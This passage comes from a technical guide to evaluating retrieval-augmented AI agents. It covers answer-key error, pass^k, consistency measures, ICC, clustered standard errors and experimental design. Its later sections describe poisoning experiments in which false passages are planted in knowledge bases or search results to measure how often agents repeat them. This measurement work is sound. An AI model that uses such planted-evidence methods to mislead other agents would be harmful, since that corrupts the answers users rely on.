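Two entries are impossible because the knowledge-grounded agent disagrees with the key on only 2% of questions. If the key is wrong on 8%, the agent must share at least three-quarters of the key's errors, which limits its true accuracy to between 90% and 94%. The closed-book agent's true accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to 93%. The ranges overlap, so the 13-point lead doesn't establish which agent is more accurate. The tester still needs to estimate k, either from a checked sample or by using a range of plausible values. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reviews the methods that medical researchers use when they have no perfect reference standard.

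Automated checks for contradictions don't replace any of this. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes software that extracts facts from a set of documents and flags pairs that conflict. The software found several answers that matched the key even though the retrieved text included a contradiction. A grader looking only at answers would miss that contradiction. But like Julka's check of answers against passages, the software doesn't test whether the documents are true.

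### When matching the knowledge base is the goal

Sometimes the knowledge base contains the primary record, and an answer key written from it is correct. If a shop's policy gives customers 30 days to return a purchase, then "30 days" is the right answer to a question about that policy, even if the manager who wrote it meant to type 60. The same applies to questions about what a contract states or what someone said in a particular interview.

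The answer key should come from the approved policy currently in force. The agent's knowledge base may hold an old version or a summary, and a key written from that copy would hide any differences between the copy and the approved policy. A policy can also contain claims about matters the organisation doesn't decide. If one claim is that the law gives customers 14 days to cancel an order, the tester has to check the law.

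If a tester only wants to know whether an agent reports its documents faithfully, an answer key written from those documents is suitable. The tester should then publish the result as agreement with the knowledge base, because readers will take "accuracy" to mean that the answers are true.

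## Which statistics mistake steadier answers for better ones?

A tester with an independent answer key can still misread the results, because reports on agents often include figures besides accuracy. Several of these rise when an agent becomes steadier, even if it isn't right more often. Each measures something useful, but none alone shows that answers have improved.

In the earlier example of 100 two-choice questions, accuracy was 70% with and without the knowledge base. The table applies some common measures to that example, assuming that the closed-book agent's runs are independent and that each has a 70% chance of being right.

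| Measure | Closed-book | With the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right in all of three runs (pass^3) | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Right in at least one of three runs (pass@3) | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| pass^3 divided by accuracy | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | 0 | 1 |

The knowledge base appears to double the agent's performance when measured by pass^3 but to reduce it when measured by pass@3.

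### Success in every run

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time. Pass^k is the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance for one task is p^k. With k = 3, the closed-book agent scores 0.7³, or about 0.34. The knowledge-grounded agent scores 1 on 70 questions and 0 on the other 30, which averages 0.70. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automated tests can pick out the attempt that works.

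The difference between accuracy and pass^k can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from running coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repairs. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts, but its pass^5, the chance that five attempts at the same repair all succeed, was 15.5%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a company that needs the same repair to work every time.

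An agent's pass^k can't be higher than its accuracy, and the two are equal when, on each task, it either always passes or always fails. This coding agent's accuracy is 34.4%, so steadier answers alone could raise its pass^5 from 15.5% to at most 34.4%.

*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by single-run accuracy to measure robustness. This makes agents of different ability easier to compare, but the ratio still doubles in the example, from 0.49 to 1.00.

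*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. It then uses McNemar's test, which compares how many tasks move in each direction, to check whether the number always solved has changed. In the example, 70 questions would become always solved and none would stop being so, so the test would give overwhelming evidence of a change. The study also compares the number of successes on each task. The average change on this measure is zero in the example, because the knowledge base adds three successes on each of 70 questions and removes seven on each of 30.

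A fall in pass@k can show that an agent has lost the ability to answer some questions. In the example, pass@k drops from 0.97 to 0.70 because the agent can no longer get 30 of the questions right, however often someone asks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, used pass@k to interpret an accuracy gain. Further training raised a Qwen model's single-attempt success by 4 to 15 points in five business settings but hardly changed its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. They suggest that the model mainly became more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

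Testers can also miscalculate pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu explain that testers have to calculate it for each task and then average the results. Cubing the overall accuracy instead gives 0.34 for both agents in the example, even though they differ.

With n runs and c successes on a task, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

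Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Seven successes in ten runs give 35 out of 120, or 0.29. Other questions would have more or fewer than seven successes by chance, and over many questions the estimates would average 0.34.

The simpler estimate, (c/n)^k, is too high on average, because cubing exaggerates lucky results more than it reduces unlucky ones. For the closed-book agent it would average 0.39 with ten runs and 0.43 with five. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses it anyway, because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, but those zeros are needed for the average to be right. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also uses the simpler estimate, with five runs per task. A perfectly steady agent's score has no such error, so the simpler estimate makes the gap between variable and steady agents look smaller than it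 is.

### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. This equals the share of pairs of runs with the same result minus the share with different results. For the closed-book agent, two runs are both right or both wrong 58% of the time and differ 42% of the time, so the score is 0.16.

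The measure is meant to distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1.00, while one with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. An agent that is always wrong also scores 1.00 by design, so the measure is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

The score also depends on the number of runs. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being right on each question, so its true outcome consistency is 0. Five runs can't split evenly between right and wrong answers. The possible results are as follows.

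| Split of five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three against two | 62.5% | 0.04 |
| Four against one | 31.25% | 0.36 |
| All the same | 6.25% | 1.00 |

The average score is 0.2. With ten runs it would be 0.1. In general, with K runs:

expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The closed-book agent in the example would average 0.33 with five runs, twice its true score. Rabanser and colleagues gave every agent five runs, which avoids comparing scores from different numbers of runs, but erratic agents' scores are still inflated more than steady ones'. A tester can remove the error by multiplying the measured score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1, which turns the 0.2 above into 0. The formula for the measure is best taken from the published article, because the authors acknowledge a mistake in the calculation in an earlier preprint.

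### How accuracy alone changes variance

When a run scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. The variance is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

| Chance of being right | Variance | Two runs have the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 90.5% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 58% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 90.5% |

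If a knowledge base raised accuracy from 70% to 95% on every question, the runs would become much steadier, but they would become equally steady if accuracy fell to 5%. A drop in variance therefore doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) describes the same problem in comparisons between vision models and people. Two observers who answer independently, each with 95% accuracy, will both be right or both be wrong on about 90% of items, so high agreement of this kind mostly reflects their accuracy.

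Outcome consistency has this problem too, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. An agent with overall accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.16 at 70% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%, so if two agents with these accuracies both spread their errors as randomly as possible, the more accurate one would still appear four times as consistent.

To allow for this, a tester can compare the variation between runs with the total variance that the accuracy implies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the total into a part from differences between questions and a part from differences between runs. With right-or-wrong scoring, the two always add up to a(1 − a):

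a(1 − a) = variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p) within questions

In the example, the total is 0.21 for both agents. All of it comes from differences between runs for the closed-book agent, and from differences between questions for the knowledge-grounded agent.

### Intraclass correlation

ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions, so it is 0/0.21 = 0 for the closed-book agent and 0.21/0.21 = 1 for the knowledge-grounded one. A tester can use ICC to decide whether to pay for more runs or more questions, because when it is near 1, running the same question again adds almost no information.

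Mustahsan and colleagues also use the ICC to rate agents. Following guidelines from clinical research, they call a value of at least 0.75 good reliability and one below 0.5 poor. They would consider an agent with 73% accuracy and an ICC of 0.66 far more consistent than one with the same accuracy and an ICC of 0.30. By this standard, the knowledge base in the example raises the agent's rating from the worst possible to perfect.

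Their advice to trust an accuracy gain only if ICC also rises can lead a developer to distrust a real improvement. Suppose someone corrects the documents behind the 30 wrong answers, and the agent now has a 99% chance of being right on every question. Accuracy rises from 70% to 99%, but ICC falls from 1 to 0 because the remaining errors are random and no question is harder than another. If the agent were right every time, ICC would be undefined, since it would be zero divided by zero.

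Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for the amount expected by chance, doesn't separate steadier answers from more accurate ones either. For two runs of the same agent, it has the same long-run value as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa still depends on accuracy and is undefined when both sets of answers are perfect.

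With few runs, the basic estimate of ICC can be too high for the same reason as the naive estimate of squared bias. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, correct it in the same way, by subtracting the expected chance variation. Without this correction, the closed-book agent's ICC would be about 0.17 with five runs instead of 0. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula omits the correction, but with their 64 runs the error would be only about 0.02.

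### Repeated runs are not extra questions

Ten runs on each of 100 questions produce 1,000 answers. The knowledge-grounded agent gives the same answer to a question in all ten runs, so these amount to only 100 independent pieces of evidence about its accuracy. Statistics that treat all 1,000 answers as independent overstate the evidence.

This affects the standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 1,000 independent answers and 70% accuracy, the standard error would be the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points. That is correct for the closed-book agent, which has the same chance of being right on every question. The knowledge-grounded agent's standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or 4.6 points. Its accuracy on similar new questions could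 plausibly be from 61% to 79%, but dividing by 1,000 would wrongly give a range of 67% to 73%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a remedy from the social sciences, called clustered standard errors, to the testing of language models. The calculation starts from the ordinary squared standard error. It then adds a term for every pair of answers in the same group, or cluster:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs of (score₁ − mean)(score₂ − mean)

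n is the total number of answers, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. With ten runs per question, there are 90 ordered pairs per question. For the knowledge-grounded agent, each pair contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on the 70 right questions and (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49 on the 30 wrong ones. The sum is 567 + 1,323 = 1,890, and dividing by 1,000² gives 0.00189. Adding the ordinary variance of 0.00021 gives 0.0021, and the square root gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. For the closed-book agent, the pairs cancel out on average, leaving a standard error of 1.4 points.

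When every question has the same number of runs, the tester can take a shortcut by averaging the runs on each question and then calculating the standard error from those averages, as if each question had been asked once.

Zhou and colleagues explain that treating R runs per question as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1) × ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. With ten runs and an ICC of 1, the factor is 10, so the standard error is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A knowledge base that makes answers steadier raises the ICC and makes this error larger, so testers are most likely to overstate their precision when they test a steady agent.

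Pooling repeated runs understates uncertainty by similar amounts in real and simulated results. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. Intervals that pooled all the runs were typically half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other could not be told apart. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points when they grouped the runs by task and 2.5 when they pooled them.

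Even people who know about this mistake can easily make it. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for confidence intervals that divides by the total number of answers, then a few paragraphs later give the correct variance, in which extra runs reduce only the part that comes from differences between runs. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates clustered errors from a table of results, cites Miller for the finding that errors can be three times larger once the tester allows for repeated answers. Miller's figure came from different questions about the same passage of text.

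That case matters for knowledge bases because several questions may depend on one document. Suppose the 100 questions in the example draw on ten documents, ten questions each, and three of the documents are wrong. The agent's 30 wrong answers then have only three causes, and clustering by document raises the standard error from 4.6 to 14.5 points. Even 14.5 points may be too low. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions.

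Runs can share more than a question and a document. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists frozen copies of retrieved text, caches and servers among the things that link one response to another. In the extreme case, the service caches its first answer and returns it nine more times, so the agent looks perfectly steady even though it answered the question only once.

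The correct standard error also depends on what the tester wants to know.

| | Closed-book | With the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for similar new questions | 1.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Standard error for these 100 questions only | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the ten overall scores | 4.6 points | 0 |

The last row shows a figure that appears in many reports. The knowledge-grounded agent scores exactly 70% in all ten runs, so a tester might report its accuracy as 70% ± 0. The ± 0 describes how repeatable the score is on these questions. As Wang notes, the spread between runs leaves out the luck in which questions were chosen, and most testers want to know about other questions too.

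The same reasoning applies to the difference between the two agents. Measured accuracy didn't change, but the standard error of the change is about 4.8 points, so on new questions of the same kind the knowledge base might raise or lower accuracy by as much as nine points. To narrow that range, the tester would need more questions, because further runs of the same ones would barely help.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. Average accuracy stays the same and the runs stop varying, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Averaging many runs would have removed the variation between runs without increasing the variance between questions.

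### Answers that change while accuracy doesn't

An accuracy score can also stay the same when many answers change, as in the example. Counting the answers that differ before and after an update would reveal this, but the count would also include ordinary variation between runs.

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, separate the two. Their method requires at least two runs per question on each version of the knowledge base. For each question, the tester compares both old answers with both new ones, which gives four pairs, and works out the share that disagree. The tester then compares the two old answers with each other and the two new answers with each other. Averaged over all questions:

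excess change = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within a version

They tried this on 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. A DeepSeek model answered each question using eight web pages from a search index. The index first contained one-seventh of a large collection of pages, then all of it. The prompt, the search method and the model settings stayed the same. Another model judged whether answers meant the same thing, without seeing the answer key or which index each answer came from.

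Answers differed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons between the two versions and 10.9% of comparisons within one version, an excess of 10.25 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.4). Exact-match accuracy, the share of answers whose wording matched the key, fell by only 1.5 points.

Accuracy fell only slightly, but many answers changed. In 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the key and 34 started matching it. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to a different one, which can't affect accuracy. When asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the model twice answered "The Devastator" with the smaller index and twice "The Executor" with the larger one. Forty questions showed a complete switch of this kind, with both runs agreeing on one answer before and on another afterwards, and these questions accounted for nearly all of the excess change.

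The direction of the accuracy change varied between tests. On 200 trivia questions, excess change was 2.1 points and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. When Ning and Li repeated part of the main test with a larger DeepSeek model, excess change was 8.75 points and accuracy rose by 3 points. This evidence comes from one family of models and one way of enlarging one collection, so the size of the effect may differ considerably elsewhere. Ning and Li also kept the retrieved pages fixed between repeated runs. If an agent writes new queries on each run, the within-version comparison also has to include that variation.

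Excess change measures how much the answers moved, not whether they improved. In the 100-question example, a run with the knowledge base and a run without it disagree 42% of the time. Two runs without it also disagree 42% of the time, and two runs with it never disagree, for an average of 21%. Subtracting that average from 42% gives an excess of 21 points, even though the knowledge base didn't improve accuracy. If it had made all 100 answers right, the excess would have been only 9 points, because moving from a 70% chance of being right to 100% is a smaller change than moving from 70% to 0%.

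### Comparing exact wording

In Ning and Li's main test, answers disagreed much more often when compared by exact wording instead of meaning. The wording differed in 81.2% of comparisons between versions, but also in 74.8% of comparisons within a version, so only 6.4 points could be attributed to the larger index. Of the 40 questions with a complete switch in meaning, only two had word-for-word identical answers in both pairs of repeated runs.

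Adding a knowledge base can make wording steadier because the agent copies it from a document. Suppose a closed-book agent answers "Seti I" in four runs, "Pharaoh Seti I" in three and "Seti the First" in three. With a document in view, it answers "Seti I" every time. If the answer key has "Seti I", exact-match grading will show accuracy rising from 40% to 100% and the runs going from disagreement to agreement. Neither gain is real, because the agent was right in every run, but the apparent rise in accuracy seems to confirm the rise in consistency. Comparing answers by meaning avoids this error, although the model that judges meaning needs checking. On a sample of 50 questions, an OpenAI model's judgments matched those of Ning and Li's original judge on 95.7% of pairs.

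### Dropping declined answers

Agents with a knowledge base are often instructed to decline when they can't find an answer. Removing the declined questions before calculating accuracy means the two agents are scored on different sets of questions.

Accuracy on answered questions can overstate an agent's improvement if the agent declines the hard ones. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 54 right, and declines the other 40 every time. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 90%, which is 20 points above a closed-book accuracy of 70% on all 100. If the closed-book agent was right in 88% of runs on the same 60 questions and 43% on the other 40, the gain on those 60 is only two points.

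Counting declined answers as wrong has the opposite drawback, because the agent's accuracy would be 54% even though it gives far fewer false answers than before. Reporting correct, false and declined answers separately avoids the problem.

| Share of all answers | Closed-book | With the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 54% |
| Wrong | 30% | 6% |
| Declined | 0% | 40% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer, so a hospital might prefer the second agent and a quiz team the first.

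Declining to answer also affects consistency. An agent that declines the same question ten times is perfectly steady but gives no information. If it is right in two runs and declines in eight, dropping the declined runs makes it look steady and accurate. Ning and Li kept every "unknown" answer, and they warn that asking again only when the first answer is unsatisfactory would spoil the comparison between repeated runs.

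Testers treat failed runs differently too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* excludes runs that fail because of infrastructure problems, such as an exhausted account, so that the score reflects only the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues count timeouts as wrong answers because users would experience them as failures. Either approach can be reasonable, but a knowledge base adds a search that can time out, so excluding those runs may hide failures that the knowledge base introduced.

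*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, calculates its reliability measures only on cases where every attempt produced a gradable verdict. This rule removes more cases as the number of attempts grows. If a random 5% of attempts produce no gradable verdict, 86% of cases remain after three attempts and 60% after ten. If these failures are concentrated in difficult cases, the remaining cases are also easier than average.

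### Reporting only the questions on which runs agree

*CliniCARE-Bench* also usefully divides the cases on which all attempts agree into those where the answer is right, which pass^k measures, and those where it is wrong. The table does the same for three runs on each question in the 100-question example.

| Three runs on each question | Closed-book | With the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 34 | 70 |
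| All wrong | 3 | 30 |
| Mixed | 63 | 0 |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 93% | 70% |

With the knowledge base, the number of right answers on which all runs agree roughly doubled, from 34 to 70, but the number of wrong answers on which all runs agree rose tenfold. A report that gives only the first number leaves out the increase in unanimous wrong answers.

Reporting only the accuracy of unanimous answers misleads in a different way. It makes the closed-book agent look much better, at 93%, but leaves out 63 questions. Comparing one agent's filtered accuracy with the other's overall accuracy would be worse, because the closed-book agent would appear 23 points more accurate than the knowledge-grounded one only because the tester discarded its disagreements. Readers need all three counts to see that the knowledge base moved 36 questions from mixed to right and 27 from mixed to wrong.

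## An experiment that separates the two effects

A tester can combine these methods into one experiment on a given agent. No published study seems to include every part of the design proposed below. In RAGStress, Yang and colleagues used closed-book, clean and corrupted conditions but ran each question only once per condition. Ning and Li repeated every question in every condition, including a closed-book one, but did not plant falsehoods or correct any documents.

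### Four conditions

The agent answers the same questions several times in each condition, and the tester grades every answer against an independent answer key.

| Condition | What the agent consults | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | What the model knows, and how much its answers vary |
| As it stands | The knowledge base in its present state | The effect that users get |
| Corrected | A copy with the false statements put right | How much harm those statements do |
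| Planted | The corrected copy with one recorded falsehood per question | The inheritance rate |

Reviewers make the corrected copy by checking the passages that answer the test questions. They also make a harmless edit wherever a falsehood will go, so the last two conditions differ only in whether the text is true. The corrections and the answer key should come from independent sources.

The prompt can also affect the comparison. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) instructed a small Llama model to answer only from the retrieved text. The model was right in 77.6% of runs with unaltered passages and 83.7% of closed-book runs, which required a different instruction. With true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it had answered most of the questions correctly closed-book. Ning and Li used the same prompt in every condition, and it let the model use its own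 knowledge as well as any evidence supplied.

Planted edits can fail without anyone noticing. When Fasolino's program tried to change a number in each of three passages, it succeeded in all three only 6% of the time, because most passages had no suitable number. In an earlier version of the study, a programming mistake put a false passage into the condition meant to have none, and Fasolino withdrew four claims because of this and other problems. The tester should therefore compare the edited text with the original for every question.

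### Two controls that add no knowledge

For the stored-answer control, the tester saves the agent's first closed-book answer to each question and returns it every time. These answers are as accurate, on average, as a single closed-book run, but they never vary, so they would get a perfect score on the outcome consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. If the stored answers score as well as the knowledge base on some measure, an agent can reach that score without learning anything, so the measure can't show a gain in accuracy.

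The voting control takes the most common closed-book answer to each question. A knowledge base can beat the stored answer just by making the agent give its usual answer more often, and a vote has the same effect. If the knowledge base also beats the vote, its documents probably supplied correct answers that the model didn't usually give. A vote needs several runs per answer, though, so a knowledge base that only matches the vote may still be cheaper to use.

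Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for storing the answer, because a model's answers can still vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores varied between runs at temperature zero, sometimes more than before. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, compared six methods for improving a model's answers against a stored answer. On 60 arithmetic problems, the entire improvement came from the one problem where the model's answers differed when Sethi repeated the request at temperature zero.

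### What each pattern of results supports

The table uses Domingos's definitions. Bias is the share of questions where a vote over the runs is wrong, and variance is the share of runs that differ from the vote. The voting control's error rate is therefore the closed-book bias.

| Change from closed-book | Inheritance rate | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Variance falls, bias does not | Any | Answers are steadier. Single answers may be more accurate, but a closed-book vote would do about as well. |
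| Bias falls, variance does not | Any | The documents have corrected some of the model's usual answers, but runs still disagree as often. |
| Both fall | Low | Answers are steadier and more accurate, and the agent rejects many of the false statements it was tested on. |
| Both fall | High | Answers are steadier and more accurate with these documents, but the agent will probably repeat new errors in them. |

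If variance falls and bias rises, the knowledge base has replaced some right answers with consistent errors. A low inheritance rate supports the third claim only if the agent read the planted passages. To claim that bias has not fallen, the tester needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a fall large enough to matter.

### 400 questions, five runs each

In this invented data set, the agent attempts each of 400 questions five times in every condition. To keep the votes simple, all the wrong answers to a question are the same. The table groups questions by how many of the five runs were right.

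| Questions | Closed-book | As it stands | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The knowledge base was wrong about the 40 questions in the third row. On the 40 in the last row, the search never found the relevant passage. The next table adds up the runs and includes both controls, with the closed-book vote also stored and repeated.

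| | Closed-book | Stored answer | Closed-book vote | As it stands | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,360 of 2,000 | 272 of 400 | 320 of 400 | 1,600 of 2,000 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 68% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Right in all five runs | 45% | 68% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Variance | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bias | 20% | 32% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The knowledge base as it stands raised the share of questions answered correctly in all five runs from 45% to 80%, a gain of 35 points. The stored answer reached 68% without any documents, so 23 of those 35 points required no new knowledge. The stored answer also reduced variance as much as the knowledge base did.

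Accuracy was 12 points higher with the knowledge base than in single closed-book runs. To calculate the confidence interval, the tester subtracts the share of closed-book runs that were right from the share of knowledge-base runs that were right on each question. The differences are 0, +0.4, −0.6, +0.8 and 0 for the five groups. Over the 400 questions, they average 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.354. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 95% interval is 8.5 to 15.5 points, which excludes zero.

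Compared with the closed-book vote, however, the gain is zero, with an interval of −4.4 to +4.4 points. The knowledge base changed the usual answer from wrong to right on 40 questions and from right to wrong on another 40. Real agents can have similar results. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a test of 252 questions about images, searching corrected 33 of a Qwen model's errors and introduced 28 new ones.

With the corrected copy, the agent's accuracy was 10 points higher than the vote's (interval 7.1 to 12.9). In the planted condition, the agent gave the planted answer in 1,240 of 2,000 runs, or 62%. It did so in all five runs on 240 questions, in two runs on 20 and in none on 140. With the corrected copy, it gave the same false answers in all five runs on eight of the 240 questions, or 2% of all runs. The inheritance rate is the difference between these rates, 60 points (interval 55 to 65).

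With the current knowledge base, variance fell but bias did not, which matches the first row of the table of patterns. After the corrections, both fell but the inheritance rate was high, which matches the last row. The developer can claim steadier answers now and greater accuracy once the 40 passages are corrected, provided someone keeps checking the documents.

### Choosing the number of questions and runs

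The precision of a comparison depends on how much the knowledge base's effect differs between questions and how much the answers differ between runs. Wang gives the calculation for paired conditions:

squared standard error = (between-question variance + within-question variance / runs) / questions

The within-question part is the sum of the run-to-run variances in the two conditions. For the 12-point gain in the example, the within-question part is 0.125, all from the closed-book runs, and the between-question part is 0.101. We can use these figures to work out what other designs would have achieved.

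| Questions | Runs per question | Runs per condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | ±3.5 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | ±6.4 points |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | ±3.1 points |

Ten times as many runs on the same 400 questions would narrow the interval only from ±3.5 to ±3.1 points, because more runs reduce the uncertainty within each question but not the uncertainty from having only 400 questions. In the coding tests by Zhou and colleagues, unlimited runs could have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%, because about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs.

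One run per question would be the most precise choice for a fixed number of runs, but it can't measure variance or supply a vote. New questions also need checked answers, which cost money. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for a given budget:

best number of runs = √(within-question variance × cost of a question / (between-question variance × cost of a run))

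If adding a question costs 20 times as much as running it once in each condition, the best number of runs per question in the example is about five. They recommend estimating the two variances in a pilot with two or three runs per question, then spending the rest of the budget on more questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, gives similar advice for reworded questions and recommends at least three wordings of each.

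The tester can then use the sample-size calculation that Miller recommends. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is about 7.85 times the variance of the per-question differences, divided by the square of the difference. With five runs, that variance is 0.126 in the example, so detecting a five-point gain over single closed-book runs takes about 394 questions. The comparison with the vote, which matters most, has a variance of 0.2 and needs about 630 questions, so 400 were too few.

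More runs can settle the narrower question of which agent is better on a fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, on 500 software repairs, it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. The result applies only to those 500 repairs.

The questions also need to draw on many different documents. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, the standard deviation of a score on 100 maths problems was 2.65 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.24 points when all 100 came from ten templates.

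A very accurate closed-book agent leaves little room for improvement because, as Sethi points out, a method can only correct errors the model has made. Even if every change is an improvement, an exact paired test needs at least six changed questions for a significant result, since five would give a p-value of 0.06. In one of Sethi's tests the model had made only four errors, so even a perfect method could not have produced a significant result. A tester who counts closed-book errors in the pilot would find this problem before running the full experiment.

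### What to fix beforehand and what to report

Ning and Li recorded their plan in advance and opened the answer key only after they had fixed the retrieved documents, the answers and the judgments of which answers matched. They also varied the order of the conditions to guard against changes in the service. For the combined experiment, the tester should settle the following before seeing any results:

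- the questions, how they were chosen, and the dated answer key;
- the model version, prompt, temperature, search settings and frozen copies of the knowledge base;
- the planted answers, after checking that each edit is present and false;
- the rules for matching answers, breaking tied votes, and counting declined answers and failed runs;
- the number of questions and runs, the main comparison, and the smallest difference that would matter.

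The main comparison should be between the knowledge base as it stands and the closed-book vote. The tester can run other analyses afterwards, but should label them as exploratory.

The published results should give the number of right, planted, other wrong, declined and missing answers in each condition, alongside both controls. They should also give the accuracy differences with their intervals, the bias and variance, the number of questions corrected and spoiled, and the number of unanimous wrong answers. Publishing the per-question results as well lets others recalculate the intervals.

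The report should also state how often the agent searched and how often the planted passage reached the model. In Sethi's study, the methods designed to catch and replace doubtful answers replaced none on the 60 arithmetic problems, so their scores there didn't show whether replacement works. Similarly, a knowledge base would look harmless if the agent never searched it.

### Agents that search in several steps

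When an agent searches repeatedly, a planted falsehood can cause a wrong answer that doesn't contain the falsehood itself. Suppose a question asks where the architect of a bridge was born, and a planted passage names the wrong architect. The agent may look up that person and correctly report their birthplace. The tester therefore has to work out in advance what final answer each falsehood would lead to. Planting some falsehoods about the architect and others about the birthplace would show whether early errors do more damage than late ones.

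In theory, errors could accumulate quickly. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (2026) calculates that an agent with a 30% chance of choosing the wrong person or thing at each of three steps goes wrong 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) if it never recovers. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, also lists compounding errors among the main risks. But later steps can also repair an error. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), models answering chemistry questions often dropped a substance named in their first partial answer from the next query, and did so less often in later steps. This may be self-correction, although some of the dropped names could have been right.

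*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) is one of several 2026 experiments that measured how agents handle bad evidence while they search. Shah and Ozgur built four invented collections of web pages, with 15,476 articles in all, and kept 587 questions that GPT-5 could not reliably answer without looking anything up. They placed one false article at the top of the first search results. Over ten runs per question, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available and it could have kept searching. Its average number of tool calls hardly changed, going from 6.45 to 6.61. In a small sample, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The false article was written to be convincing and always came first, so an ordinary error would probably do less damage.

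Agents recovered more often in *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026). Each search returned one newly generated document, and *DeepStress* separately varied how many documents were factual, how many were relevant and how many came from a trustworthy-looking source. Averaged over 12 systems and these three tests, accuracy was 66% when all the documents were good, 57% when half were, and 30% when none were. The cost per question was nearly twice as high when none of the documents were good as when all were. Some agents searched much more, and others no more than before.

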